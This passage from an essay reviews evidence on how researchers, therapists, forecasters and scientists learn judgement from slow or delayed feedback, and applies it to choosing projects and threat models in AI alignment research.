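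Another objection is that the tasks differ in difficulty, because the rule usually involves one feature and the feel for the categories involves two. Le Pelley, Newell and Nosofsky tested a rule that combined two features, such as "short, upright lines belong in category A", and found that deferred feedback did as much harm to this as to learning by feel. Edmunds, Carpenter and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning*, then repeated both sets of experiments, using patches of dots as well as lines. People made 600 judgements each, and these are some of the average scores over the last 100, where guessing would give 50%:

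| Pictures | What people had to learn | Feedback after each trial | Feedback after every six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | Rule with one feature | 85% | 84% |
| Dots | Combination that is hard to state | 82% | 71% |
| Lines | Rule with two features | 82% | 74% |
| Dots | Rule with two features | 75% | 72% |

Deferred feedback clearly harmed learning of the two-feature rule with lines, but with dots the drop was small enough to be due to chance. Edmunds and colleagues conclude that neither the two-system theory nor its rivals can easily explain this. Their averages leave out people who had barely learned anything, which makes deferred feedback look less harmful than it was. For the two-feature rule with lines, they excluded 17 people from the deferred group and only 3 from the other.

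The most robust finding is that people can learn a simple rule even when feedback is delayed. Delay may still impair learning when the rule is complicated, even if people can state it. *Criterial Noise Effects on Rule-Based Category Learning* (Ell, Ing and Maddox, 2009) found that delay harmed even rule-based learning when people had to keep a lot in working memory.

Even when people know a simple rule, they may need quick feedback to learn the cutoff. In *Is There a Criterion in Criterial Learning?*, Crossley, Pelzer and Ashby (2026) told participants the rule, for example that thick bars are A and thin bars are B, and had them learn how thick a bar must be to count as A. Delaying feedback by 3.5 seconds slowed their learning, but an equally long pause between trials did not. In a second experiment, people had to discover which of six features mattered, and the delay had no statistically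 significant effect. This is rather weak evidence. The first result disappears if the analysis includes the participants whom the experimenters excluded as outliers, and the second experiment had only 17 people per group, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. But newcomers to alignment could face a similar problem. A mentor can tell them that unexplained gaps in a model's reasoning are a warning sign, but they will still have to learn how large a gap is worth worrying about.

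These experiments support using explicit models rather than gut feeling in slow fields. A researcher who has stated a rule can still check it when the result comes in, whereas a vague impression has probably changed by then. But threat models involve many conditions, so they are more like the complicated rules than the simple ones, and it is probably important to write them down rather than rely on memory.

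Falling back on rules is also dangerous. In the information-integration task, a simple rule is wrong but still beats guessing, so people who use it get some encouragement to continue. Similarly, a researcher who judges every threat model by one feature, such as whether anyone has demonstrated it in a current model, might do well enough that they never look for a better method.

### Outcomes that never arrive

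Einhorn and Hogarth's argument about the employer and the waiter suggests that people who see only the outcomes of their own choices should learn badly. Elwin, Juslin and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Constructivist Coding*. Participants learned to make decisions with selective and biased feedback, and their performance did not suffer. The experimenters' explanation is that people use their general knowledge of the task to fill in the outcomes they don't see, rather than simply recording the ones they do.

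Three further experiments in *What is coded into memory in the absence of outcome feedback?* support this account. When people don't see an outcome, they store the one they think most likely. This happened both when feedback depended on a person's decision, as it does with funded proposals, and when it depended on the outcome itself, as when researchers hear about a method only if it worked.

The effect of filling in missing outcomes depends on what the person needs to know. The skilled research lead in the earlier example funds 20 proposals out of 100 and sees 8 succeed. If she judges the field by the outcomes she has seen, she will think 40% of proposals would succeed. If she remembers all 80 rejected proposals as failures, she will think only 8% would. The true figure is 20%. She can misjudge this rate and still rank proposals well, which may partly explain why selective feedback did so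 little harm in the laboratory.

It can still distort her confidence. Those 80 failures came from her own opinion of the proposals, but she may remember them as 80 cases in which she was right. The lead with no skill also rejects 80 proposals, 48 of which would have succeeded. She remembers them all as failures and will probably see no reason to run any of them. So Elwin and colleagues' result is reassuring about tasks where people already have a roughly accurate picture and can fill the gaps sensibly. It is much less reassuring about threat models, where researchers are still trying to check whether their picture is accurate.

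### Feedback that makes people worse

*The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) combined 607 measured effects of telling people how they were doing, from 23,663 observations. Feedback improved performance by a moderate 0.41 standard deviations on average, but lowered it in more than a third of cases.

The effects varied widely. If they followed a bell curve with that average and a third of them below zero, their standard deviation would be about 0.95, more than twice the average benefit. Some of the variation must be chance, since there were only about 39 observations per effect, but Kluger and DeNisi found that neither sampling error nor the difference between praise and criticism could explain the harmful results. In a later summary, they report no evidence that feedback about success and feedback about failure differed in their average effect.

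Kluger and DeNisi explained their results in terms of attention. Feedback can direct a person's attention to the details of the task, to how hard she is trying, or to herself, and they found that it worked less well as attention moved towards the self. They called this theory preliminary and said the kind of task also mattered in ways researchers still understood poorly.

If they are right, "taste" is a slightly unfortunate word for a mentor to use, because it sounds like a personal quality. A newcomer who hears "you have poor taste in projects" may wonder whether she belongs in the field. She can learn what to change from a comment like "This experiment would have come out the same whether or not the model was deceptive." That comment is also closer to task information, which is a second reason to expect it to help more.

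### From seconds to years

A delay of a few seconds is an odd model for a delay of years. If learning by feel depends on a chemical process that ends within seconds, then a delay of an hour is as bad as a delay of a decade, and feedback arrives far too late for people to develop even tactical taste. But the neonatal nurses developed their hunches even though the blood test was slow, so people must have some other way to turn late feedback into intuition.

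Memory for particular events may help people learn from delayed feedback. *Instrumental learning in social interactions* describes a study of people with Parkinson's disease, which damages the striatum, a region involved in learning from immediate reward. They learned poorly when feedback was immediate but normally when it came late. In healthy people, late feedback produced more activity in the hippocampus, which supports memory for events, and they remembered the feedback better. So delay seems to change how people learn, at least over short intervals, without always preventing learning. However, *Does Acute Stress Impact Declarative and Procedural Learning?* cites evidence that delay also impairs people's ability to pick up the rules of an artificial grammar.

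On this view, a nurse can learn from a late blood test because she still remembers the baby clearly. A researcher on a two-year project has a harder time, because she has to remember what the early results looked like and what she thought of them, after learning things that make her old view seem foolish. Notes and saved plots could remind her of both when the outcome arrives. This fits Dunn and colleagues' finding that delay did little harm when nothing similar interfered with people's memory of the picture, but their longest delay was five seconds, so we can't assume that the same remedy works over two years.

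The number of cases is an even bigger difference. A participant in one of these experiments can make 320 judgements in a session, while a researcher who does three projects a year would need more than a century to make as many. With so many trials and random assignment, psychologists can show that a delay reduced accuracy, and can change one detail at a time to find out why. But most of the participants are students who are new to the task and will never do it again. Even people who became chess grandmasters unusually fast needed about 3,000 hours of practice, according to Larrick and Feiler. Over that length of time, people also ask colleagues what they missed, invent new cues and leave jobs they are bad at, none of which participants can do in these experiments. The experiments can therefore show that people learn little from an hour of late feedback, but not how twenty years of it affects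 a professional.

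## Career records of professionals and scientists

Many professionals have spent decades in jobs with slow or noisy feedback, and some left records. If experience were enough to teach judgement, they would get better the longer they worked.

### Which professions develop expertise

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that two groups of researchers disagreed sharply about experts because they had studied different kinds of work. Decision researchers mostly studied people who judge behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, and thought poorly of them. Cognitive scientists mostly studied people with more static subjects, such as physicists, and were impressed.

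He listed experts as performing well in astronomy, chess, mathematics, physics, accounting, test piloting, insurance analysis, and the judging of livestock, soil and grain. He listed them as performing badly in clinical psychology, psychiatry, counselling, student admissions, personnel selection, parole decisions, lie detection, intelligence analysis, stockbroking and behavioural research, which was roughly his own profession. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists because they do some parts of their jobs well and others badly.

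Shanteau credited the difference to features of the task. The last column of this table applies them to AI threat models.

| Feature | Where experts do well | Where experts do badly | AI threat models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they judge | Things | Behaviour | Behaviour, mostly of future systems |
| Does it change? | Little | A lot | With each generation of models |
| Do experts agree on what they see? | Yes | No | Often not |
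| Predictability | Higher | Lower | Unknown |
| Attitude to errors | Some expected | Few expected | Some expected in research, none affordable at the end |
| Repetition | Frequent | Rare | Rare |
| Feedback | Available | Unavailable | Unavailable for the final outcome |
| Analysis | Objective | Subjective | Partly objective |
| Can people split up the problem? | Yes | No | To some extent |
| Decision aids | Common | Rare | Rare |

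Threat models do badly on most of these features, but the features tend to occur together, so we can't tell from the list which ones matter. Soil judges, for example, have nearly all the advantages, while parole officers have nearly none. Weather forecasters are a useful exception because their subject keeps changing, but they make a prediction every day and learn the answer within a day. Larrick and Feiler report that when meteorologists gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time, whereas people in general are right about 70% of the time when they are 90% confident. So people can probably develop expertise in a changing subject if the feedback is good enough. This is mildly encouraging for tactical taste but doesn't help much with threat models.

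### Therapists who could see their results

Psychotherapy has some of the best career records, because many clinics ask patients to rate their symptoms throughout treatment. Orlinsky and Rønnestad surveyed more than 4,000 therapists over twenty years and found that most felt they were still developing professionally.

Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues (2016), in *Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?*, tested whether therapists get better with experience by examining 18 years of patients' scores from the counselling centre of a large American university. The records covered 170 therapists and 6,591 patients. Before every session, patients filled in a 45-item questionnaire about their distress, their relationships and how they were coping with work or study. They mostly went to whichever therapist had a free slot, so experienced therapists were not deliberately given the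 hardest cases. Therapists could see the scores as they came in and use them however they liked.

The average patient improved by 0.94 standard deviations, about as much as in clinical trials. But improvement fell by 0.012 standard deviations for each year that a therapist had worked at the centre, a tiny decline equivalent to one fewer success among 148 patients each year. The decline remained when Goldberg and colleagues allowed for how ill patients were at the start, how long they stayed in therapy, how many patients the therapist was seeing, and how much experience the therapist had before joining. However, experienced therapists lost slightly fewer patients after only one or two sessions.

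Goldberg and colleagues point out that 67 of the therapists, or 39%, still had an upward trend. This probably overstates how many really improved, since half of the therapists had 19 patients or fewer, and a line through 19 noisy scores will often slope upwards by chance. In the main statistical model, which allows for this noise, the estimated standard deviation of therapists' true trends is about 0.017 a year. If those trends follow a bell curve around the average of −0.012, about 24% of therapists were improving, and even a therapist near the top 5% was gaining only about 0.015 a year.

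Most other evidence supports the same conclusion. FORRT's *Do psychotherapists improve with time and experience?*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records one attempt to replicate the study and counts it as successful. That replication, by Germer and colleagues in 2022, found largely no association between experience and outcome. Researchers have also rated therapists directly, which avoids the noise that events in patients' lives add to outcomes. *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* reports competence ratings from standardised role-plays with 29 therapists. Those with more years of experience scored somewhat lower, though the sample was small enough for this to be chance. An older review of studies comparing trainees with professionals found a modest benefit from experience, but such comparisons can't separate experience from other differences between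 the two groups.

Goldberg and colleagues also describe a study of 23 trainees who got better at helping skills and at forming a good relationship with their patients, but whose patients' symptoms improved no more than before. A supervisor who watched only the sessions would have concluded that the training was working. Research mentors are in much the same position when they see a newcomer's proposals become clearer and more fluent.

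Therapists had a fresh score before every session, and half of the treatments lasted about eight weeks or less, so delayed feedback doesn't explain these results. A more likely explanation is that the scores were only outcome feedback. A therapist could see from them that a patient was still depressed, but not what to change. Therapists also had no obligation to act on the scores.

### An agency that practised on its results

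The same research group studied a second organisation, the Calgary Counselling Centre in Canada, in *Creating a Climate for Therapist Improvement* (2016). Therapists there also collected scores from patients, but did much more with them. According to *Do psychotherapists improve with time and experience?*, a Society of Clinical Psychology article by three members of the group, supervisors routinely reviewed patients' outcomes with each therapist. Every two weeks, staff could also meet an outside consultant to discuss patients who were not improving and choose specific skills to practise, such as strengthening the relationship with the patient.

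| | University counselling centre | Calgary Counselling Centre |
|---|---|---|
| Therapists | 170 | 153 |
| Patients | 6,591 | 5,128 |
| Period | 18 years, with 4.7 years per therapist on average | 7 years |
| Use of patients' scores | Up to each therapist | Supervision, consultation and practice |
| Change in patients' improvement per year, in standard deviations | −0.012 | +0.035 |

The Calgary figure of 0.035 a year is for the whole agency. Individual therapists improved at almost the same rate, 0.034 a year, so the agency's gain did not come simply from hiring better therapists or losing worse ones. Over seven years, the agency's gain adds up to about 0.25, an improvement most patients would welcome.

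The scores also helped therapists correct mistakes they could not otherwise have noticed. One client of the centre's director of counselling initiatives seemed less anxious by his third appointment and said he was sleeping and eating better, but his questionnaires showed that he was as depressed as when he started.

However, no therapist could have detected her own improvement from her own patients, because their outcomes vary widely (standard deviation 1.10). To show an improvement of 0.17 after five years, by the same standard of proof as in the earlier calculations, she would need about 517 patients before the change and 517 after it. The agency could see the trend only because it pooled all its therapists' records. Research organisations could pool project predictions in the same way, although even a large one would take a long time to collect a thousand.

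The comparison between the two centres is weaker evidence than the table might suggest. There was no control group, and Calgary introduced its measures together, which makes it hard to tell which of them worked, as James, Saxon and Barkham (2024) point out in *Transforming the Effectiveness and Equity of a Psychological Therapy Service*. The researchers also had a stake in the results. Scott Miller, a coauthor of both studies, promotes this approach, and Calgary Counselling Centre's *Our pillars* describes him as meeting its counsellors regularly to support it. Robbie Babins-Wagner, another coauthor of the Calgary study, ran the centre. *The role of deliberate practice* (Chow, Miller and colleagues, 2015) gives the case for practice some further support. It found that the time therapists spent on improving their skills predicted their clients' outcomes, but years of experience did not. However,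 the study had only 17 therapists, and Miller was again a coauthor.

James and colleagues studied a similar effort in stages, following 35 therapists at a failing service in the English health system through three periods of 18 months. In the first period the service ran as usual, in the second managers imposed weekly supervision focused on outcomes, and in the third the service worked with individual therapists to reduce the differences between them. Differences between therapists accounted for 4.9% of the variation in patients' outcomes in the first period, 4.7% in the second, and 1.8% in the third. Patients' outcomes also improved over the three periods. This suggests that individual help did more for the weaker therapists than general pressure to do better, which did little, though again there was no comparison service.

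It is less clear how much therapists carry over from one patient to the next. The psychologist Daryl Chow describes a 2026 study by Saadet Zumbul and Dennis Kivlighan of 45 trainees and 192 clients. Supervisors reviewed recordings of the trainees' sessions every week, and clients' distress fell as their trainees gained hours of practice, with an effect of 0.31 standard deviations. But clients who came later in a trainee's career did not benefit more than earlier ones. Chow thinks the supervision helped with each case without making the trainees better in general. Part of the effect may also have been ordinary progress in therapy, since trainees accumulate hours during the same months in which their clients recover. Similarly, if a research mentor fixes every project she supervises, her students might produce good projects only until she leaves.

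### Political experts

Political experts rarely find out definitively whether they were right, whereas therapists can at least hear from patients how they feel. Philip Tetlock set out to give political experts a clear measure of their accuracy. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he recruited 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on politics and economics, and collected about 28,000 forecasts from them between the mid-1980s and 2003. Most questions had three possible answers, typically that something would stay the same, increase or decrease, and the experts gave a probability for each.

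Tetlock scored the forecasts on calibration and discrimination. Calibration measures whether events that a forecaster gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Discrimination measures whether she gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. She needs both, because a forecaster who always states the historical average can be perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about the case in front of her.

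The average expert was about as accurate as someone who gave all three answers an equal chance. Simple rules, such as predicting that the recent trend would continue, did better than the experts, and formal statistical models did better still. Specialists were barely more accurate in their own fields than well-informed outsiders. Having a doctorate, access to classified information or many years of experience made almost no difference to an expert's accuracy.

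How the experts reasoned mattered more. Tetlock used a questionnaire to place them on a scale from hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, to foxes, who draw on many ideas and doubt all of them. Foxes did better than hedgehogs on both measures, but still worse than the statistical models. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range forecasts within their own specialty, where they presumably knew enough to argue persuasively for whatever their theory implied.

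Many experts learned little from finding out whether their forecasts were right. Tetlock had asked some of them in advance how much a given outcome would change their minds. Those who turned out to be wrong, especially the hedgehogs, usually changed their minds less than they had said they would. They explained that they had been nearly right, or that the event would still happen later. These excuses are sometimes valid, which makes them hard to give up. A researcher whose threat model predicted deceptive models by a certain year can always say that only the year was wrong.

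This is bad news for anyone who hopes that years of thinking about AI risk will produce reliable judgement, but Tetlock's study doesn't settle the matter. He chose the questions, and experts may be better at the ones they would have chosen. He also gave each forecast equal weight. A hedgehog who raises many false alarms and correctly predicts one disaster will have a poor average score, yet could have been worth listening to if the disaster was bad enough. And the experts had worked for years without anyone scoring their forecasts, so the study says more about experience without feedback than about what people could learn with it. (Tetlock later worked on training forecasters, with better results.)

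Some of the original forecasts had horizons closer to those of threat models. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) examines forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about two subjects that change slowly, the spread of nuclear weapons and the borders of states. The forecasts covered the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would move. Accuracy also fell faster as the horizon lengthened for borders, where specialists had no advantage at short range.

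The nuclear specialists can't have learned their skill from their own 25-year forecasts, because hardly any had been working long enough to see one resolved. They may have learned it from the histories of earlier weapons programmes, which need reactors, enrichment plants and years of visible effort. Border changes may have no such warning signs. So people can sometimes make good judgements decades ahead without having seen the outcomes of similar judgements, provided that the process has recognisable stages. However, very few countries acquired nuclear weapons in this period, so the specialists' advantage depends on a handful of cases.

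### Scientists and their best papers

Research careers bear more directly on the question than careers in therapy or politics, and nearly every scientist leaves a public list of results. In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), Sinatra, Wang and colleagues studied 2,887 physicists with careers of at least twenty years. They counted the citations each paper received within ten years and looked at where each physicist's most cited paper fell in the sequence of their work. They then checked the pattern in other sciences.

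A scientist's most cited paper was equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence of papers they published. For a physicist with 50 papers, the first, the thirtieth and the last each had about a one in 50 chance of being the most cited. Scientists do tend to publish their best-known work fairly early in life, but Sinatra and colleagues found that this was because they publish more papers then. Randomly shuffling the citations among each scientist's papers hardly changed the pattern.

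They explained this with a model that fits on one line:

*c* = *Q* × *p*

In the equation *c* = *Qp*, *c* is the number of citations a paper receives, *p* is the luck of the project, drawn from the same distribution for everyone, and *Q* is a number specific to the scientist. If two physicists both have a project with a *p* of 10, the one with a *Q* of 6 gets 60 citations and the one with a *Q* of 2 gets 20. Sinatra and colleagues estimated *Q* from scientists' papers and found that it stayed about the same throughout a scientist's career.

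If project taste improved with experience and led to more cited papers, *Q* should rise, and even a small rise would be noticeable. Suppose a physicist writes 50 papers, and luck multiplies or divides a typical paper's citations by about 2.7 (one standard deviation on a natural logarithmic scale). If better judgement raised the citations of her last 25 papers by 20%, her most cited paper would come from the second half of her career about 60% of the time. A 5% gain would make it about 53%, and even that would be unlikely to occur by chance in a sample of 2,887 physicists.

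### Whether a constant *Q* means that taste doesn't grow

The weakest step is inferring taste from citations. A paper can collect citations because its topic is fashionable or because it introduced a convenient method, and an important result in a small field may collect few. *Q* also includes everything else that consistently affects a scientist's citations, such as her technical skill, her writing, her reputation and the quality of her students. Some of these should improve with age, since an established scientist has more money and a better-known name. If her papers still do no better than her early ones, something else may be getting worse, perhaps her taste or the amount of time she has for research.

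Scientists may also take on harder problems later in their careers. A physicist who learns to recognise important questions could spend her later career on ones where most attempts fail, and her average paper would then look no better. Competition can also hide improvement. Larrick and Feiler describe how American football teams assess college players well enough that early picks have better careers on average than later ones, yet no team reliably beats the others at it, because they all invest in the same expertise. Similarly, an older scientist competes for attention with younger ones who have learned from her papers, so her judgement could improve while her relative position stays the same.

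The flat record in Sinatra and colleagues' study could hide some real growth because of how the physicists were selected. All of them had stayed in research for at least twenty years, and people are more likely to stay if their early papers do well, which is partly luck. If lucky early papers raised the early average, later work would have to be better to match it. Nobody can tell from citations alone how much growth the flat record hides, if any.

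The record begins with a scientist's first paper, which is an even bigger gap for onboarding. By then she has usually spent a year or more with a supervisor who suggested the problem, rejected bad ideas and explained the field. If people learn most of their taste in this period, *Q* would look constant from the first paper onwards despite having been learned. A constant *Q* therefore fits the view that people acquire judgement mainly from others and add little from their own few projects. It would also fit talent that no supervisor could change, and the citation records can't distinguish between the two.

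The physicists' records are fairly strong evidence that a scientist's work does not reliably become more influential as she gains experience, but much weaker evidence about whether training could help her choose better problems.

### Hot streaks and repeated failure

Although the best paper's position in a career is random, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2018) found in *Hot streaks in artistic, cultural, and scientific careers* that the second and third best works tend to appear near it. About 90% of the 20,040 scientists in their data had at least one hot streak, a period in which their papers did markedly better than usual. Scientists usually had only one streak. It lasted 3.7 years on average, and they did not publish more papers during it.

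So *Q* isn't quite constant, which leaves room for scientists to improve. But a streak was equally likely to begin at any point in the sequence of a scientist's work, and afterwards she returned to roughly her previous level. If streaks came from judgement built up over the years, they should start late in a career and last. A good topic that eventually runs out seems a more natural explanation.

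In *Understanding the onset of hot streaks* (2021), Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues examined what people worked on before and during their streaks. They tended to try various topics or styles beforehand, then concentrate on one when the streak began. Neither exploring nor concentrating was enough alone. The pattern might reflect taste, since someone has to recognise which topic deserves the next four years. It might also reflect luck, since a person who tries many topics is more likely to come across a good one. Either way, it is a reason for newcomers to try several small projects before committing to a threat model.

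Citation records contain only the projects that led to papers. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the dynamics of failure across science, startups and security*, studied repeated failures instead. Their largest dataset contained about 777,000 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health. They also followed start-up founders trying to sell their companies or take them public, and terrorist organisations trying to carry out deadly attacks.

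Yin and colleagues found that among people who eventually succeeded, later failed attempts were better than earlier ones and came in quicker succession. If success were only a matter of trying until luck arrived, the later attempts should have been no better. People who never succeeded also kept trying, often many times, but showed no such improvement. The two groups could look alike at the first attempt but were already diverging by the second.

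"Quantifying the dynamics of failure across science, startups and security" models each attempt as a set of components, such as the hypothesis, methods and preliminary data in a grant application. For each component, a person can reuse the best version from her recent attempts or make a new one. If she draws on enough past attempts, she keeps what works and redoes only the weak parts, so each attempt is faster and better. With fewer than a threshold number, she keeps starting from scratch. The change at the threshold is abrupt, so two people who learn in almost the same way can end up with very different results.

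This grant dataset is some of the best evidence here that people can learn from a few slow outcomes. An applicant may wait most of a year for a decision, but it comes with reviewers' comments, so she knows which components to keep. Newcomers to alignment research could try the same approach by keeping what worked from a failed project and getting someone to explain what didn't. But success in the dataset meant winning the grant, so applicants may have learned what review panels like, and the panels judged the projects before anyone knew the results.

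## Tests of whether researchers can predict experimental results

Asking researchers to predict the result of an experiment, then comparing their predictions with the actual result, tests their judgement more directly than a grant decision does. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) did this for AI research in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, and asked language models the same questions.

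### Which of two ideas works better

Each question gives a research goal and describes two methods of reaching it. For example, both might be ways of jailbreaking a language model, or getting it to answer requests that its developers trained it to refuse. The person predicts which method will do better on a set of benchmarks, or standard tests. Wen and colleagues collected the methods and their results from papers at the main AI conferences, and used a language model to summarize the methods without the results. They kept only pairs compared on at least three benchmarks, and counted the method that did better on more of them as the right answer. Students then checked the test questions against the original papers, which left 1,585 questions.

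For the human comparison, Wen and colleagues chose 45 difficult pairs from five topics in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. They recruited five researchers for each topic, about two thirds of whom had published on it. The researchers spent an average of nine minutes on each pair. The ranges in this table come from the usual formula for the uncertainty in a percentage and account only for chance.

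| Who predicted | Pairs | Right | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 45 difficult | 48.9% | 34–64% |
| Trained AI system | 45 difficult | 64.4% | 50–78% |
| Trained AI system | 1,585 (full test) | 77% | 75–79% |
| Trained AI system | 33 unpublished | 63.6% | 47–80% |

The experts got 22 of the 45 pairs right and the AI system got 29. With so few pairs, each score has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and the gap between the scores is only about one and a half times its own standard error, so the comparison is weak evidence that the system is better than the experts. The experts' score is still disappointing. If each expert had been right 60% of the time and they had made their mistakes independently, the majority would have been right about 68% of the time, which is outside the range in the table. Either most of the experts were right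 less than 60% of the time or they tended to make the same mistakes.

The experts agreed with each other to some extent. An expert's answer matched the majority of the panel 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare with the agreement between reviewers at a large AI conference. This figure is raised by counting each expert as part of the majority she is compared with. Five people answering by coin toss would each match their majority 68.75% of the time on average. The experts' figure is about three and a half standard errors above this, so they were probably using some of the same cues, but those cues led them to the right answer no more often than chance.

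One of the cues may have been mathematical sophistication. Wen and colleagues picked out pairs in which the more mathematical method had lost, and found that the mathematics often misled the experts but not the AI system. The test is somewhat unfair, because choosing pairs this way penalizes anyone who gives the mathematics any weight, who would have an advantage if the more mathematical method had won. But the result suggests a cue that a newcomer could easily pick up from senior colleagues without either noticing that it doesn't work.

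Wen and colleagues also tried to estimate the best human performance by keeping only the most accurate expert on each topic. These five experts scored 60.0%, but Wen and colleagues chose them by their scores on the same questions. If five people guessed at random on nine pairs, the average number per topic, the top scorer would get about 69% right. The result is therefore no evidence that even the best experts could do the task.

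This tested first impressions. A researcher choosing her own project can spend weeks on it, read the code and try a small version before she commits. She probably also knows more about the two options than a summary could contain. But researchers judge most of their ideas on first impressions, because they can't spend weeks on every one.

### What 6,000 results taught a language model

The AI system started as GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that scored 51.9% on the full test even when it could search for related papers. Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on 6,000 older pairs labeled with the winner of each, and its score rose to 77%. It couldn't have remembered the answers, because every test pair included at least one method published after GPT-4.1's knowledge ended.

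This result seems to show that descriptions of AI methods contain usable cues about which will work, and that a learner who sees enough results can find them. In the lens model, 77% accuracy on a balanced set of pairs corresponds to a correlation of about 0.54 between prediction and outcome, so environmental validity for questions of this kind would have to be at least that high. This would be good news about project taste, where it was unclear whether valid cues existed at all. The experts' poor score would mean that they hadn't learned the cues, perhaps because they had seen too few results or had never tested themselves on the ones they saw.

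The source of the pairs is one of several things that could undermine the inference. Researchers don't usually publish a new method that loses to its rivals, so a model might score well by picking the newer method in each pair, without understanding it. Wen and colleagues checked for this by measuring accuracy separately on pairs in which the newer method won and pairs in which the older one did. The system was about equally accurate on both, which is fairly strong evidence that it wasn't relying on this shortcut. They also added the names of famous laboratories to the descriptions of losing methods, which did not lead the system to choose them.

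Wen and colleagues then looked for shortcuts they hadn't thought of. A language model proposed hundreds of features that might distinguish the methods the system preferred, such as being more specialised, and the researchers kept 289 for testing. On average, the system was right 81.3% of the time when the winning method had more of the feature, and 68.5% when it had less. So the system relies on some of these features, but it is usually right even when they favour the losing method. Some of the features may also be good reasons to expect a method to work.

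Selection is harder to deal with. Methods that failed completely rarely reach a conference, even as baselines. The system has therefore learned to tell good published methods from slightly worse ones, whereas a newcomer mostly needs to tell promising ideas from hopeless ones. The 33 unpublished pairs, which compared new ideas with existing methods, are a better test of this. Half the new ideas came from an AI system and half from human experts. Researchers spent an average of 103 hours implementing each idea and reported the result whether or not it was good. The system predicted 21 of the 33 results correctly, but random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve.

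Some of the improvement may also come from consistency. Language models often change their answer when the two options appear in the opposite order, so Wen and colleagues asked each question both ways and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. A model that guessed at random each time would be marked right only a quarter of the time. GPT-4.1 may therefore have known more than its original score of 51.9% suggests but applied that knowledge inconsistently, and part of what it learned may have been to give the same answer twice. That would still be worth learning, as shown by the statistical formulas that outperformed the clinicians they were copied from.

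The inference seems more likely right than wrong for published methods and is unproven for new ones. It is less clear how far it applies to people. A researcher who completes three projects a year would need 2,000 years to see 6,000 results of her own. But GPT-4.1's examples came from papers, and a person who guessed the winner of ten published comparisons each working day would get through 6,000 in about two and a half years, so exercises built on past results look attractive.

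Another of Wen and colleagues' results suggests that such practice would not be enough by itself. They trained an older model, GPT-3.5, on the same 6,000 pairs, and it improved only from 45.0% to 53.7%. They suspect that it reasoned less well and knew too little about recent AI research. If so, results are most useful to someone who already knows the field, and a newcomer might not learn much from them.

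Wen and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 write out its reasoning for each training pair, kept the reasoning that led to the right answer, and trained a copy of the model on it. This copy scored only 48%. They think the reasoning was often unsound, because the model that wrote it was close to guessing and was sometimes right by luck. A person who invents an explanation for every result could also end up learning from unsound reasoning.

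The system that learned successfully can't list the cues it uses. Its ability is something like the intuition of the neonatal nurses, but interviewers were able to turn the nurses' intuition into a course.

### Whether senior researchers predict better

The members of Wen's panel had between two and 90 papers each, but there were only 25 members and each judged about nine pairs, which is far too little data to compare senior members with junior ones.

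Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope ran a larger test in behavioural science, published as *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018). They paid thousands of online workers to press two keys alternately for ten minutes, and varied the incentive. Some workers earned more per press, some earned money for charity, and some received only psychological encouragement. Before the results were public, 208 academic experts predicted how hard people would work in 15 of these conditions.

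Experts' accuracy did not correlate with their academic rank, citations, field or experience with this sort of experiment. A person's accuracy in predicting other conditions in the same experiment was a somewhat more useful guide. Experts as a group came closer to the right numbers than non-experts did, but they were no better at ranking the conditions by effectiveness. When researchers choose between projects, they are mostly ranking options.

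The average of the experts' predictions was very accurate and beat 96% of the individual experts. Averaging helps when each person knows a little and their mistakes differ, so it worked here but did not help Wen's panel of five. The experts could also draw on decades of published experiments on motivation, and they knew the results of three conditions before they started. An alignment researcher predicting the behaviour of a new model has less information. Still, the result gives a newcomer a reason to ask several people which project they expect to work, and to give more weight to those with a record of good predictions than to the most famous one.

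### Choosing experiments with a limited budget

Predicting a result is only part of choosing experiments well. A researcher also has to decide which results she needs and change her plan when they come in. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well 24 human experts and 20 AI models did this on eight problems typical of work at AI companies, such as selecting the best training data from a large pool of web pages.

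Jaffe and Sherburn separated taste from programming skill by having a fixed AI system, the Coder, write and run all the code. The researcher, whether a person or a model, described an experiment in words, read the Coder's report and decided what to try next. Each attempt had 40 hours on one graphics processor. The human experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the general area before starting, and did not allow them to use AI to design experiments or interpret the results.

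Jaffe and Sherburn define experimental taste as computing time saved. They take the final score of the worse attempt and see how quickly the better one reached it. If the model takes 20 hours to reach the score the expert has after the full 40, its multiplier is 2. They compare the newest models with an earlier model, Opus 5.0, and convert the result. On this measure, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 against the best human attempt at each problem, with a 95% range from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused to do one of the eight problems, but leaving that problem out for everyone barely changed the result.

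The multiplier is correct, but "2.3 times the taste" overstates how different the results were. Opus 5.5 finished only 14% further above a naive solution than the best expert did. The multiplier counts the worse attempt's whole budget, even if that attempt made its last improvement long before the end. So a model that does slightly better than an expert whose progress has leveled off can have a multiplier well above 1.

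Jaffe and Sherburn report a large variance in human performance, even though every expert had relevant research experience. Each of the 24 experts tried only one problem, once, so an expert who did well may have good taste or may have happened on a good idea early. Even if three people are equally skilled, the best of their three attempts will on average be about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. To separate skill from luck, the same people would have to do several problems each, which would take a long time at a median of 67 hours of work per attempt.

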